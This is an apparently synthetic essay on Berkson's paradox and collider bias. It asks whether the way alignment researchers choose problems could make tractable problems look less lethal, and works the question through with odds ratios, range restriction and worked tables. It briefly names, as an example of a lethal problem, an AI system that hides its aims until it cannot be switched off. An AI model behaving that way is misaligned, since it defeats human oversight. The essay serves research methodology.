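# Berkson's paradox and the choice of AI alignment problems by tractability

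## The question and the terms it needs

Berkson's paradox is a statistical effect of selection. Two traits that are unrelated in a whole population can be correlated in a sample because both influenced which members were selected. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the effect in 1946 for hospital patients. Epidemiologists have since suggested it as an explanation for puzzles such as the "obesity paradox", in which obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among people with chronic diseases, although it goes with higher mortality in the general population. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) gives this example.

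AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. A recurring criticism of the field, in the researcher John Wentworth's phrasing, is that it works where the light is. Critics say, roughly, that researchers pick problems with fast feedback, where they can learn within days whether an attempt worked, and that among the problems they have picked, those with the fastest feedback seem the least likely to get anyone killed. They conclude that the field is working on the wrong problems.

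That "so" may not be justified. The problems with quick feedback may really be the harmless ones, or the way people choose problems may only make them look harmless. Speed of feedback and danger could be unrelated across all the problems anyone could work on, yet negatively correlated among the problems people have taken up. In that case, the pattern would not be evidence about what makes a problem dangerous. Whether selection alone can produce such a pattern is a statistical question, and it has a definite answer once the terms are defined.

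### Problems, their traits and the rule that picks among them

The *population of problems* consists of all the problems that researchers could study, whether or not anyone does. It includes stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon, which many people work on, and problems about much more capable systems that nobody has yet described clearly enough to start working on. A *studied problem* is one that researchers have taken up, like the chatbot problem. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between people. In *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, Kenah (2021) separates the eligible population (everyone who could enter a study) from the study population (those who did).

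The line between selected and unselected cases is less clear for alignment problems than for people. Nobody keeps a register of alignment problems as a hospital does of its patients, and what one researcher counts as a single problem ("make the model honest"), another may count as twenty. The amount of study also varies widely, from one blog post to the work of a team of forty. A yes-or-no split is enough for the argument, but any result holds only for the population of problems that someone had in mind.

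*Tractability* is how readily work on a problem makes progress, measured here mainly by how fast and how clearly attempts get feedback. Lowering the rate at which a chatbot complies with harmful requests scores high, because a team can run a thousand such requests in an afternoon and count the refusals. (Fast feedback isn't the same thing as progress. A team can learn within the hour, every hour, that it has failed again. Still, speed of feedback is what the critics have in mind, and it's easier to observe.)

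A problem's *lethality* is how much leaving it unsolved would increase the chance of a catastrophe that kills people. A system that hides its aims until nobody can switch it off would score high, while a chatbot that overpraises its users' poems would probably score low. A highly lethal problem may still be quite likely to get solved in time, so high lethality doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

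Two traits have a *correlation* when they vary together. The correlation is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to go with low values. The critics describe a negative correlation, in which problems with faster feedback tend to be less lethal. Two traits are *independent* when knowing one gives no information about the other. If tractability and lethality were independent, learning that a problem gives feedback within a day would not change a sensible person's estimate of its lethality.

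It's often simpler to treat tractability and lethality as yes-or-no traits. The natural measure of their association is then the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a tractable problem is lethal divided by the odds that an intractable one is. Suppose there is one lethal problem for every three nonlethal ones among tractable problems, while the two kinds are equally common among intractable problems. The odds ratio is then one third. A value of 1 means the traits are independent, a value below 1 means they are negatively associated, and a value above 1 means they are positively associated.

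The last term is the *selection rule*, the probability that a problem is studied, given its tractability and lethality. For example, if funders backed nine in ten of the problems that have a quick test and one in ten of those that don't, whatever their lethality, the selection rule would depend only on tractability. The rule describes the combined result of many separate decisions by grantmakers, laboratories and students choosing thesis topics, so nobody has to announce it or even be aware of it.

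### Why a shared effect links its causes

A causal diagram can represent the choice of alignment problems with three variables, "tractability", "lethality" and "studied". An arrow runs from tractability to studied because quick feedback attracts researchers, and another runs from lethality to studied because some researchers look for whatever seems most dangerous. No arrow connects tractability and lethality. "Studied" is a *collider*, a variable that two other variables both influence.

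A collider creates no association between its causes in the whole population, but one can appear when someone looks at only some of the collider's values, for instance only at the problems for which "studied" is yes. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) explains why, using the example of a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but don't cause each other. If a person with heart disease lacks the variant, something else probably made her ill, and it may have been smoking. So heart patients without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, although the variant and smoking are unrelated in the whole population. If these were the only two causes of heart disease, the absence of one would perfectly predict the presence of the other among these patients.

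The same reasoning applies to research. If someone is working on a problem with very slow feedback, they must have some other reason for choosing it, and a good guess is that the problem is lethal. Quick feedback can be enough to explain why someone chose a problem, even if it isn't lethal.

Restricting attention to something downstream of "studied" has the same effect as restricting it to "studied" itself. Hernán and colleagues show this by adding a fourth point to their diagram, a drug that doctors prescribe for heart disease. Looking only at people who take the drug also links the gene and smoking. Someone who knows the alignment field only from its published papers is in the same position, since a problem has to be studied before there can be a paper about it. The two arrows in the alignment diagram are assumptions. Whether lethality influences what people work on is a factual question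 about researchers and funders, which the diagram can't settle. If it has no influence, "studied" is not a collider for these two traits.

### Berkson's hospital patients

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, examined studies that infer an association between two conditions by cross-tabulating them among hospital patients. Kraus retold his original hypothetical example in 1954, in *The Use of Hospital Data In Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*. An investigator wants to know whether gallbladder disease might cause or aggravate diabetes, so he compares how common gallbladder disease is among a hospital's diabetics and among its patients with refractive errors of the eye. Berkson showed that the two shares could differ in the hospital even when gallbladder disease and diabetes had no association in the population as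 a whole. This could happen simply because each disease independently had some chance of bringing a person to the hospital.

Berkson's paradox is best known today for producing negative associations, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* introduces it that way. But Jiang and Ding (2016) point out in *The Directions of Selection Bias* that in Berkson's own numbers, the two diseases were *positively* associated among the patients.

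Gallbladder disease is itself a reason to enter hospital, so it adds patients to both the diabetic group and the comparison group, who have refractive errors, but it can add proportionally more to one than to the other. If diabetes alone seldom sends anyone to hospital, having gallbladder disease as well makes a diabetic several times more likely to be admitted. If refractive errors alone send people there rather more often, gallbladder disease raises their chance of admission by a smaller proportion. Gallbladder disease is then more common among the diabetics in hospital than among the comparison patients, and the two diseases seem to be linked. Kraus likewise observes that a false link is especially likely when the two groups' chances of admission differ a good deal.

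Jiang and Ding give the general formula, which they describe as well known. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between two yes-or-no traits by a single number, the *interaction ratio*. For tractability and lethality it is

interaction ratio = [P(studied | both traits) × P(studied | neither)] ÷ [P(studied | tractable only) × P(studied | lethal only)],

where P(studied | both traits) is the probability that a problem gets studied if it is both tractable and lethal, and so on. An interaction ratio of 1 leaves the odds ratio as it was. Berkson's two diseases had an odds ratio of 1 outside the hospital, and the admission probabilities he chose gave an interaction ratio above 1, hence the positive association inside. This simplicity is peculiar to the odds ratio. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that the risk ratio (one probability divided by another, with no odds involved) can shift under selection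 even when the interaction ratio equals 1.

The better-known negative cases compare people who have a trait with everyone else in the sample. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) imagine a class of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Half the class reads 10,000 randomly chosen charts and finds a risk ratio of 1.0. The other half reads only the 1,427 charts from the rheumatology clinic and finds a ratio of 0.11, as though gout protected people from arthritis. People with neither disease rarely visit a rheumatologist, so a patient there who doesn't have gout is quite likely to have arthritis. In the formula, P(studied | neither) is close to zero, which lowers the whole ratio. Berkson's comparison patients were in hospital for eye problems, so his table included many people with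 neither disease. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) supports this account with algebra showing that the odds ratio is too low when the comparison group is hospital patients without the target disease, but may be too high or too low when the group is patients with one specific other condition.

For alignment, the corner in question holds problems that are slow to work on and harmless if ignored. Few people seem likely to take those up, which is the intuitive reason to expect the negative version. But the sign depends on the selection rule and on the comparison. Comparing tractable problems with those that companies study for commercial reasons would be closer to what Berkson did than comparing them with all other studied problems, and it could give the opposite sign.

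Berkson's example also assumed that a person with two diseases is more likely to be admitted than a person with one, an assumption Kraus called untested. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* describes a related problem. In Berkson's model, each condition adds independently to the chance of admission, but a doctor who sees two conditions together may be much more likely to admit the patient than the separate chances would suggest. According to the paper, such decisions may matter more than Berkson's arithmetic. A funder could easily behave like that doctor. She might fund a problem that is both deadly and easy to test far more eagerly than the separate effects of those traits would suggest. That raises P(studied | both traits), which works against a negative correlation.

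All of these results are about patients, and none of the papers applies them to alignment research. Applying them there is an inference that treats problems as patients, tractability and lethality as two diseases, and the decision to work on a problem as hospital admission. The mathematics holds for any kind of unit, but it is uncertain whether researchers and funders choose problems even roughly as a given selection rule describes.

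### Correlation and level

The critics of alignment research conflate the question of whether tractability and lethality are correlated among studied problems with the question of whether studied problems are, on average, less lethal than unstudied ones. They point out that the quick problems look harmless beside the slow ones, and conclude that the field has left the deadly problems alone. Their observation is evidence about the correlation, but their conclusion is about the average.

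A sample can be high in two traits even when they are negatively correlated within it. Among the rheumatology clinic's patients, gout and arthritis are strongly negatively associated, but both are more common than in the general public because having either disease tends to bring people to the clinic.

The average can also change while the association stays the same. Weiskopf and colleagues imagine a second clinic, only for rheumatoid arthritis, which everyone with confirmed or suspected arthritis attends. Half of the gout patients seen there have arthritis, compared with one in a hundred of the gout patients in the full set of charts, yet the risk ratio between gout and arthritis is still 1.0. In a research field, the average could change in the opposite direction. The field's problems could be much less lethal than the neglected ones even if tractability and lethality were uncorrelated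 within the field, so a critic who looked only for that correlation would miss the difference.

Epidemiologists have had to deal with a version of this themselves. Kenah notes that the traditional definition of selection bias considers only whether a measure of association differs between the study population and the eligible population, and he proposes a wider one that also catches distortions in how common the disease and the exposure are. The distinction matters at least as much for alignment, because different evidence answers each question. To estimate the correlation among studied problems, a critic needs a list of them and some honest scores for tractability and lethality. To compare averages he also needs the lethality of the problems nobody has studied, and those are the ones about which people know least. (The argument from worlds where iterative design fails, in which building,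 testing and repairing does not catch the fatal error, concerns something else again: which problems in the whole population are lethal, whoever studies them.)

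## Choosing problems for tractability alone

Taken literally, the streetlight criticism of the field is that researchers choose problems only for their tractability and ignore lethality. "Studied" is then not a collider for the two traits, so selection can't make them look correlated if they are independent, however strongly it favours tractable problems.

### The proof, and 400 problems

Take all the problems at one level of tractability, for example those where an attempt gives a clear answer within a day. Researchers study some share of them. Because the researchers ignore lethality, that share is the same for the deadly problems in the group as for the harmless ones, so the studied part of the group has the same mix as the whole group. In symbols, with T for a level of tractability and L for a degree of lethality, Bayes' theorem gives

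P(L | T, studied) = P(L | T) × P(studied | T, L) ÷ P(studied | T).

When the rule ignores lethality, P(studied | T, L) equals P(studied | T), so P(L | T, studied) equals P(L | T). At any given level of tractability, lethality therefore has the same distribution among studied problems as in the population. If the two traits are independent in the population, they are also independent among the studied problems.

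Kenah has an epidemiological version, which he calls the cohort condition. If disease has no bearing on who enters a study once exposure is known, the risk of disease at each level of exposure is the same inside the study as outside it. Any measure of association that uses only those risks then carries over too, up to random variation. (Random variation matters for short lists. Among twenty studied problems, luck alone would often produce a correlation of 0.2 in one direction or the other.)

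Suppose there are 400 problems, 100 for each combination of the two traits, and researchers study 80% of the tractable ones and 10% of the rest.

| | Population | Studied |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable, lethal | 100 | 80 |
| Tractable, not lethal | 100 | 80 |
| Intractable, lethal | 100 | 10 |
| Intractable, not lethal | 100 | 10 |

The odds ratio among the studied problems is (80 × 10) ÷ (80 × 10) = 1, as in the population. Half of the studied tractable problems are lethal, and so are half of the studied intractable ones. Although 160 of the 180 studied problems are tractable, the sample is representative of the population in lethality. Half of the 220 problems that nobody took up are lethal too.

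If tractability and deadliness were independent, a field that chose problems only for their tractability would work on the deadly ones as often as a field that chose at random. That is a weak defence of people whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but choosing no better than chance is a different failing from the neglect of deadly problems that critics allege.

The same argument works with the traits swapped. Jiang and Ding point out that selection on either trait alone leaves the odds ratio unchanged, because the interaction ratio is then 1. Researchers who picked the most frightening problems without considering feedback would also create no correlation, although they would raise the average lethality of the problems they studied.

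### When tractable problems really are less lethal

If the critics are right about the population, tractable problems are less often lethal than intractable ones. For example, 50 of the 200 tractable problems might be lethal, compared with 100 of the 200 intractable ones, which gives an odds ratio of one third. Under the same rule as before, researchers study 40 lethal and 120 nonlethal tractable problems, and 10 lethal and 10 nonlethal intractable ones. The odds ratio among studied problems is still one third, but their lethal share is about 28%, compared with 37.5% in the population, because most of the studied problems are tractable.

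Unlike the odds ratio, the ordinary correlation coefficient for these counts changes, from -0.26 in the population to -0.18 among the studied problems. Only 20 of the 180 studied problems are intractable, so tractability varies little in the sample and can account for little of the variation in lethality. This is *range restriction*, the change in a correlation that comes from seeing only part of the range of one variable. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, illustrates it with age and running speed. Someone who measured only students of the usual college age would find little relation between the two, although toddlers and octogenarians run slower than healthy twenty-year-olds.

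How much the correlation shrinks is easiest to calculate on a continuous scale. Let tractability and lethality each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be jointly normal with a correlation of -0.5. Any such pair can be written as

lethality = -0.5 × tractability + remainder,

where the remainder is independent of tractability and has variance 0.75. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026), which deals with studies that admit people whose first measurement passes a cutoff, uses the same decomposition and draws the consequence that matters here. Since the remainder is independent of the first variable, it's also independent of any selection made on that variable alone. Choosing problems for tractability changes the distribution of tractability and leaves the remainder as it was.

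Researchers now study the most tractable 10%. The cutoff z for the top tenth of a bell curve is 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has height 0.1755. Dividing that height by the share kept gives the average tractability of the studied problems, 0.1755 ÷ 0.1 = 1.755. Call this average m. The mean square of tractability above the cutoff is 1 + zm, so the variance that remains is

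k = 1 + zm - m² = 1 - m(m - z) = 1 - 1.755 × 0.473 = 0.169.

The quantity k is the variance left in a standard normal variable after keeping only its top share. Here k is about one sixth, so about five sixths of the variance in tractability is gone. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (Elwert and Segarra, 2020) gives the general formula for how such a cut affects any set of jointly normal variables, taken from a 1965 result by the statistician Tallis. It uses the share of variance removed, which is 1 - k. Animal breeders also use the share removed, but they call it k. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) gives that share as 0.86 when breeders keep the top 5%, which is a k of 0.14 in the notation used here.

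Two results follow from k and m. After selection, the covariance of the traits is -0.5 × k, or about -0.085. The variance of tractability is k, and that of lethality is 0.25 × k + 0.75, or about 0.79. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation among studied problems:

-0.5 × √k ÷ √(0.25k + 0.75) = -0.23.

The mean lethality of the studied problems is -0.5 × 1.755, or 0.88 standard deviations below the population's. In general, the mean of the second variable moves by the correlation times the movement in the first. *Decoding Failure Biases IBLT Count Measurements* (2026) derives the same rule for normally distributed measurement errors in a data structure. About 81% of all problems are more lethal than the studied average. Researchers study fewer than one in a hundred of the most lethal tenth of problems, whereas they would study one in ten if the traits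 were independent.

Selecting for tractability alone here excludes nearly all of the deadliest problems, which lowers the average lethality of those studied. It also hides the correlation between tractability and lethality. A critic who had only the list of studied problems would find a weak relation between the two, and might wrongly conclude that the selection did little harm.

| Share of problems studied, most tractable first | k | Correlation among studied problems | Mean lethality of studied problems |
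|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | -0.50 | 0 |
| 71% | 0.50 | -0.38 | -0.24 |
| 50% | 0.36 | -0.33 | -0.40 |
| 10% | 0.17 | -0.23 | -0.88 |
| 5% | 0.14 | -0.21 | -1.03 |
| 1% | 0.10 | -0.18 | -1.33 |

The second row uses a threshold from Elwert and Segarra, who report that dropping the bottom 29% of a bell curve removes half its variance. Most of the loss of correlation comes early, while the average keeps falling as the field becomes more selective. A field that rejected only its least tractable problems would already make the correlation noticeably harder to see.

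### What survives selection, and what can be recovered

The slope is the same in every row of the table, with each extra standard deviation of tractability going with half a standard deviation less lethality, using the population's standard deviations. Gkatzionis and colleagues prove more generally that if the outcome in a linear regression doesn't influence selection, the slope and intercept are the same in the sample as in the population. This holds however the chance of selection depends on the explanatory variable. So someone who wants to know how lethality changes with tractability is better off estimating a slope than a correlation.

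Psychologists who evaluate entrance examinations have dealt with range restriction for decades. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students solely on an entrance examination. Every applicant has an examination score, but only admitted students get grades, and the correlation between scores and grades is lower among them than it would have been if the schools had admitted everyone. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging such an examination by how well it ranks the people it let in. Critics and defenders of alignment research would commit the same fallacy if they assumed that the correlation among studied problems holds for problems in general.

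The standard correction, which Pfaffel and colleagues attribute to Thorndike, runs the calculation backwards. With r for the correlation in the sample and u for the standard deviation of tractability in the population divided by that in the sample, the population correlation is

u × r ÷ √(1 + r²(u² - 1)).

In the example, u is 1 ÷ √0.169, or 2.43, and the formula converts -0.23 back to -0.5. It assumes that the relation is linear and that lethality varies equally around the line at every level of tractability. It also requires the spread of tractability in the whole population. An examination board has that figure on record, but for alignment problems someone would have to estimate it. Still, guessing how quickly an unstudied problem would give feedback seems easier than guessing how lethal it is, and the formula doesn't require the lethality of any unstudied problem.

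A correction like this can enlarge a correlation, but if the sample correlation is zero, the corrected correlation is also zero.

### Two exceptions that aren't really exceptions

The correlation shrinks in the table because researchers there choose problems from only one end of the tractability range. It would grow if they chose from both ends. Suppose they studied only the most tractable 5% and the least tractable 5%, which might describe a field divided between quick experiments and very difficult theory. The variance of tractability among studied problems would be about 4.4 times the population's, and a population correlation of -0.5 would appear as -0.77. Mean lethality would stay the same as the population's because the two ends balance. Choosing for tractability alone can therefore exaggerate an existing correlation, but it does not create one if the traits are independent.

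The proof also requires independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose that problems are divided equally into three groups by tractability, and that a fifth of the least tractable, half of the moderately tractable and a fifth of the most tractable are lethal. The correlation across all problems is zero because the rise in lethality from the first group to the second cancels the fall from the second to the third. Researchers who studied only the upper two groups would find a negative correlation. Selection produces that correlation, but the shares behind it are accurate, and among problems of at least moderate tractability, the more tractable ones really are less likely to be lethal. Berkson's case differs because the association among hospital patients doesn't hold for people with those diseases in any part of the general population.

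### Poor judgments of tractability

Researchers don't observe a problem's tractability before they start, so they guess at it or go by something else, such as how publishable the work looks. If their mistakes are unrelated to lethality, those mistakes just add noise. The chance that they study a problem depends only on its true tractability, so the proof still holds.

Mantz (2019), in *Coping with Selection Effects*, examines the corresponding question in astronomy. He simulates 10,000 galaxy clusters whose brightness and temperature both depend on their mass, then keeps only some. When the survey selects on mass and measures it perfectly, the data are complete at every mass in the sample, so the estimated relation is unbiased. When the survey selects on brightness and the astronomer wants to study temperature, the sample is misleading if the two are still correlated among clusters of the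 same mass. Otherwise, selecting on brightness is just a noisy way of selecting on mass.

The equivalent question for alignment is whether, among equally tractable problems, lethality is related to publishability or whatever else researchers actually go by. The two might be related if frightening topics attract more readers, or if people overestimate how hard frightening problems are. Lethality would then influence which problems researchers choose, even if they all sincerely believed they were choosing for feedback.

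In another of Mantz's simulations, the survey selected clusters on a somewhat noisy measurement of mass, which left 1,419 of them. Ignoring this selection when fitting the line produced an error larger than chance would explain, though smaller than when the survey selected on brightness, the variable he was trying to predict. Scores for the tractability of alignment problems will be noisier than his mass measurements, so an estimated slope is somewhat suspect even if the field chooses problems for tractability alone.

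### If lethality itself slows feedback

Nothing so far depends on why tractable problems might be less lethal. One possibility is that lethality spoils feedback directly, for instance because nobody can safely let the failure happen to see what it looks like. A simple model of this is

feedback = ease - lethality,

where ease stands for everything else that helps researchers learn from an attempt, such as cheap experiments or an agreed measure of success. Let ease and lethality be independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let researchers study the 10% of problems with the best feedback.

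Researchers still select on a single variable, so range restriction again weakens the correlation between feedback and lethality, from -0.71 in the population to about -0.38 among studied problems. Mean lethality is also 1.24 standard deviations lower among studied problems. The field can end up with unusually safe problems even if no researcher avoids dangerous ones or thinks about danger at all.

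Ease and lethality both influence feedback, so feedback is a collider, and whether a problem is studied depends on feedback. Under Elwert and Segarra's rule for linear models, conditioning on a collider, or on anything downstream of it, adds a correlation with the opposite sign to the product of the effects along the path. Ease raises feedback and lethality lowers it, so the product is negative, and looking only at studied problems adds a positive correlation between ease and lethality.

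Its size follows from the fact that the sum of ease and lethality is independent of their difference. Selecting on the difference leaves the sum alone, and shrinks the variance of the difference from 2 to 2k. Each trait is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, which gives both of them a variance of (1 + k) ÷ 2 among studied problems, and a covariance of (1 - k) ÷ 2. Their correlation is therefore

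(1 - k) ÷ (1 + k) = 0.831 ÷ 1.169 = 0.71.

The correlation would be 0.47 if researchers studied the better half of problems, and 0.82 if they studied only the top 1%. Weighting ease and lethality equally is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If lethality counted half as much as ease, the correlation in the top 10% would still be about 0.63.

Geneticists know this result with the opposite sign, because breeders select on a sum. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* gives an example with two genes, each of which adds either one point or nothing to a trait. The four combinations are equally common at first, so the genes are independent. Individuals with neither favourable version then reproduce at a rate of 1 - s, those with one at a rate of 1, and those with both at a rate of 1 + s. This changes the association between the genes from zero to -s²/16, so among the selected,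 a favourable version of one gene tends to go with an unfavourable version of the other. The sign is reversed in the model of feedback because lethality counts against a problem there instead of for it.

The lethal problems that researchers study are therefore the otherwise easy ones. A problem one standard deviation more lethal than average must be at least 2.8 standard deviations easier than average to reach the top 10% on feedback, and only about one such problem in 400 is. For a problem one standard deviation less lethal than average, the threshold is only 0.8, which about one in five meet. Stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon may be one of the rare problems that are both lethal and quick to test.

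Researchers in this position would learn about lethal problems from a very unrepresentative set of examples. Among the studied problems that are one standard deviation more lethal than average, mean ease is about 3.1, whereas among all problems of that lethality it is 0. Good progress on the lethal problems they had chosen would be poor evidence that they could make similar progress on the others.

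## Choosing problems for tractability and lethality together

When researchers choose problems for both tractability and lethality, whether a problem is studied is a collider. The two traits can then be correlated among studied problems even if they are independent among all problems. Whether a correlation appears, and in which direction, depends on how researchers combine the two traits when choosing.

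### Where the interaction ratio comes from

The interaction ratio takes only a few lines to derive. Write P11 for P(studied | both traits), P10 for P(studied | tractable only), P01 for P(studied | lethal only) and P00 for P(studied | neither). If the population contains N11, N10, N01 and N00 problems of these kinds, researchers study about N11 × P11 of those with both traits, and so on. The odds that a studied tractable problem is lethal are therefore

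(N11 × P11) ÷ (N10 × P10),

and the odds that a studied intractable problem is lethal are

(N01 × P01) ÷ (N00 × P00).

Dividing the odds for tractable problems by those for intractable ones gives the odds ratio among studied problems:

[(N11 × N00) ÷ (N10 × N01)] × [(P11 × P00) ÷ (P10 × P01)].

The left bracket is the odds ratio in the population, and the right bracket is the interaction ratio. Jiang and Ding prove the identity the same way, but with conditional probabilities instead of counts.

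The interaction ratio doesn't contain the N's, so it is the same whether lethal problems are common or rare. Halving all four probabilities also leaves it unchanged, so the size of the field doesn't matter by itself. Correlation coefficients are less convenient because they are based on covariance. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) derives the covariance that selection creates between two independent yes-or-no traits, which depends on how common each trait is as well as on the four probabilities. But its sign is always the sign of P11 × P00 - P10 × P01, so the covariance and the odds ratio always indicate the same direction.

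### Five rules applied to 400 problems

This example starts with the same 400 problems as before, 100 in each combination of traits. The odds ratio in this population is 1, and half of the problems are lethal. Each set of four numbers in the table counts the problems that are both tractable and lethal, only tractable, only lethal, and neither, in that order.

| Rule | Chance of study | Problems studied | Interaction ratio | Correlation | Lethal share |
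|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 90, 50, 50, 10 | 0.36 | -0.19 | 70% |
| Multiplicative | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 90, 30, 30, 10 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| At least one trait | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 0 | -0.50 | 67% |
| Both traits | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 100% |
| Lethality deters | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 50, 90, 10, 50 | 2.8 | +0.19 | 30% |

Under the additive rule, a problem has a base chance of 0.1 of being studied, and each trait adds 0.4. Of the studied tractable problems, 64% are lethal, compared with 83% of the studied intractable ones. This field shows the pattern that critics of alignment research describe, even though tractability and lethality are independent among all problems.

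Under the multiplicative rule, each trait triples the chance of study, and three quarters of the studied problems are lethal whether they are tractable or not. The additive rule differs only for problems with exactly one trait, which researchers take up half the time instead of 30% of the time. That difference is enough to create a correlation between tractability and lethality among the studied problems.

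If only one problem in a hundred were lethal, the additive rule would still produce an odds ratio of 0.36, but the correlation would be much weaker, with a coefficient of -0.08.

If researchers study every problem that is tractable or lethal and no others, every intractable problem they study is lethal, so the odds ratio between the two traits is 0. The association weakens if some cases are included for unrelated reasons. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a party where tainted food and flu, which are unrelated, each always cause a fever. Among feverish guests, the odds ratio between the two is 0 if nothing else causes fever, and 0.2 if one in five guests with neither cause also has a fever. In the research field, adding 20 of the 100 problems that have neither trait would change the correlation from -0.50 to -0.33.

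If a field studies only problems that are both tractable and lethal, neither trait varies among them, so their correlation can't be computed. Among the 300 unstudied problems, the correlation is -0.50. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when both traits raise the chance of selection, the association is negative among the selected cases, the unselected cases or both. Someone who compared only unstudied problems could therefore also fall for Berkson's paradox. The multiplicative rule, for example, creates no association among studied problems but a negative one among unstudied problems, with an odds ratio of 0.18.

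In the last row, tractability attracts researchers and lethality deters them, perhaps because experiments on dangerous systems need special clearance. Selection then makes tractable problems look *more* lethal than intractable ones. If critics still found a negative correlation in such a field, the correlation in the population would have to be even more negative.

### When caring about both traits gives a negative correlation

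The additive case has a simple formula. Let a be the chance of study for a problem with neither trait, and let t and l be the amounts that tractability and lethality add to it. The interaction ratio is then

a × (a + t + l) ÷ [(a + t) × (a + l)] = 1 - (t × l) ÷ [(a + t) × (a + l)].

The ratio is below 1 if t and l are both positive, and above 1 if one is positive and the other negative. The "lethality deters" rule is also additive, with a = 0.5, t = 0.4 and l = -0.4, so its ratio is 1 + 0.16 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.8.

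Jiang and Ding prove the same result about signs when the effects of the traits add up on a logistic scale, a common way to model yes-or-no decisions, or when having both traits helps less than the sum of their separate effects. In all these cases, the odds ratio in the sample is a lower bound for the one in the population. Jiang and Ding apply this to a study of sudden infant death syndrome, in which the odds ratio between the mother's antibiotic use during pregnancy and the syndrome was 1.42. If both raised the chance of being in the study and did not interact positively, the odds ratio in the population was at least 1.42.

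The bound is useful to defenders of the field. If critics found an odds ratio of one third among studied problems, the odds ratio among all problems could be one third or anything higher, including 1. Anyone willing to guess the four selection probabilities can estimate it by dividing the observed odds ratio by the interaction ratio. Under the additive rule, one third divided by 0.36 is about 0.93, so selection would account for nearly all of the association.

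The correlation can be negative even when having both traits helps somewhat more than their separate effects combined. In Jiang and Ding's example, the chance of selection is 0.8 with both traits, 0.6 or 0.4 with only one, and 0.25 with neither. The traits add 0.35 and 0.15 separately and 0.55 together, but the interaction ratio is still five sixths. It would reach 1 only if the chance with both traits, P11, were 0.96. When P10 × P01 is greater than P00, P11 would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the association is negative however strongly selection favors problems with both traits. This is true of the additive rule in the table, which would need a P11 of 2.5.

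There is more room for a positive association when selection is rare. Nguyen and colleagues work through two scenarios adapted from Berkson's paper, in which diabetes and gallbladder disease both raise the chance of entering the hospital sample. In the first, the chance is 0.41% for people with neither disease, 0.56% with diabetes alone, 0.45% with gallbladder disease alone and 0.93% with both. The separate effects would together multiply the basic chance by about 1.5, but having both diseases multiplies it by nearly 2.3, and the odds ratio in the sample is 1.5. In the second, the chances are 0.5%, 5.5%, 3% and 10.2%, so the combined effect is only about 0.31 times the product of the separate effects. The same two diseases can therefore be positively or negatively associated in the sample, even if both always make admission more likely.

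Alignment researchers may also study only a small fraction of the problems they could. In that case, funders' extra enthusiasm for problems that are both deadly and easy to test could be enough to make the correlation between the two traits positive.

### Separate bars

Most of this carries over to traits that come in degrees. If tractability T and lethality L are independent, a problem's chance of having particular values of both is the product of two separate distributions, f(T) × f(L). Selection multiplies that by the selection rule. If the rule is itself a product g(T) × h(L), the result can be regrouped as

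[f(T) × g(T)] × [f(L) × h(L)],

which is again a product of something that depends only on tractability and something that depends only on lethality. So the two traits are still independent among studied problems, however strict g and h are.

A funder might set separate minimums for tractability and lethality and reject any problem that falls below either. A highly tractable problem must still meet the same minimum for lethality, so its tractability gives no information about how lethal it had to be to pass. The same is true if one reviewer judges tractability and another judges lethality, even if their decisions are partly random, provided that they decide independently and a problem needs both approvals.

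If tractability and lethality are already correlated across all problems, setting a separate minimum for each usually weakens the correlation through range restriction. For example, if the two traits are jointly normal with a correlation of -0.5, one problem in six is above average on both, and the correlation among those problems is about -0.14.

Gkatzionis and colleagues extend the idea of an interaction to traits of any kind by modelling the logarithm of the selection probability. In the terms used here, their rule is

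log P(studied) = d0 + d1 × T + d2 × L + d3 × T × L.

For yes-or-no traits, the interaction ratio is e raised to the power d3. If lethality depends linearly on tractability, with normally distributed scatter of variance v around the line, selection changes the slope by d3 × v. When d3 is zero, the selection rule is a function of T times a function of L, and selection leaves the slope unchanged.

Their result for the intercept is just as relevant. Selection raises it by d2 × v, which means that when d3 is zero, the studied problems are more lethal by that amount at every level of tractability. For example, if v is 1 and each standard deviation of lethality makes a problem about 1.65 times as likely to attract researchers, d2 is 0.5. The studied problems are then half a standard deviation more lethal than the population, with no new correlation. (The rule can only be an approximation, since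 the formula gives probabilities above 1 for sufficiently lethal problems.)

Real selection may not follow this formula, so Gkatzionis and colleagues also simulated samples of ten million cases under other rules, including a logistic one. When those rules had no interaction term, some bias remained, but it was small. For a given interaction, the bias was larger when a smaller share of cases was selected. The interaction estimated from their logarithmic formula still predicted the bias well when one of the traits was yes-or-no, even though the formula was wrong. When that trait was normally distributed, the estimated interaction did not predict the bias in a simple way.

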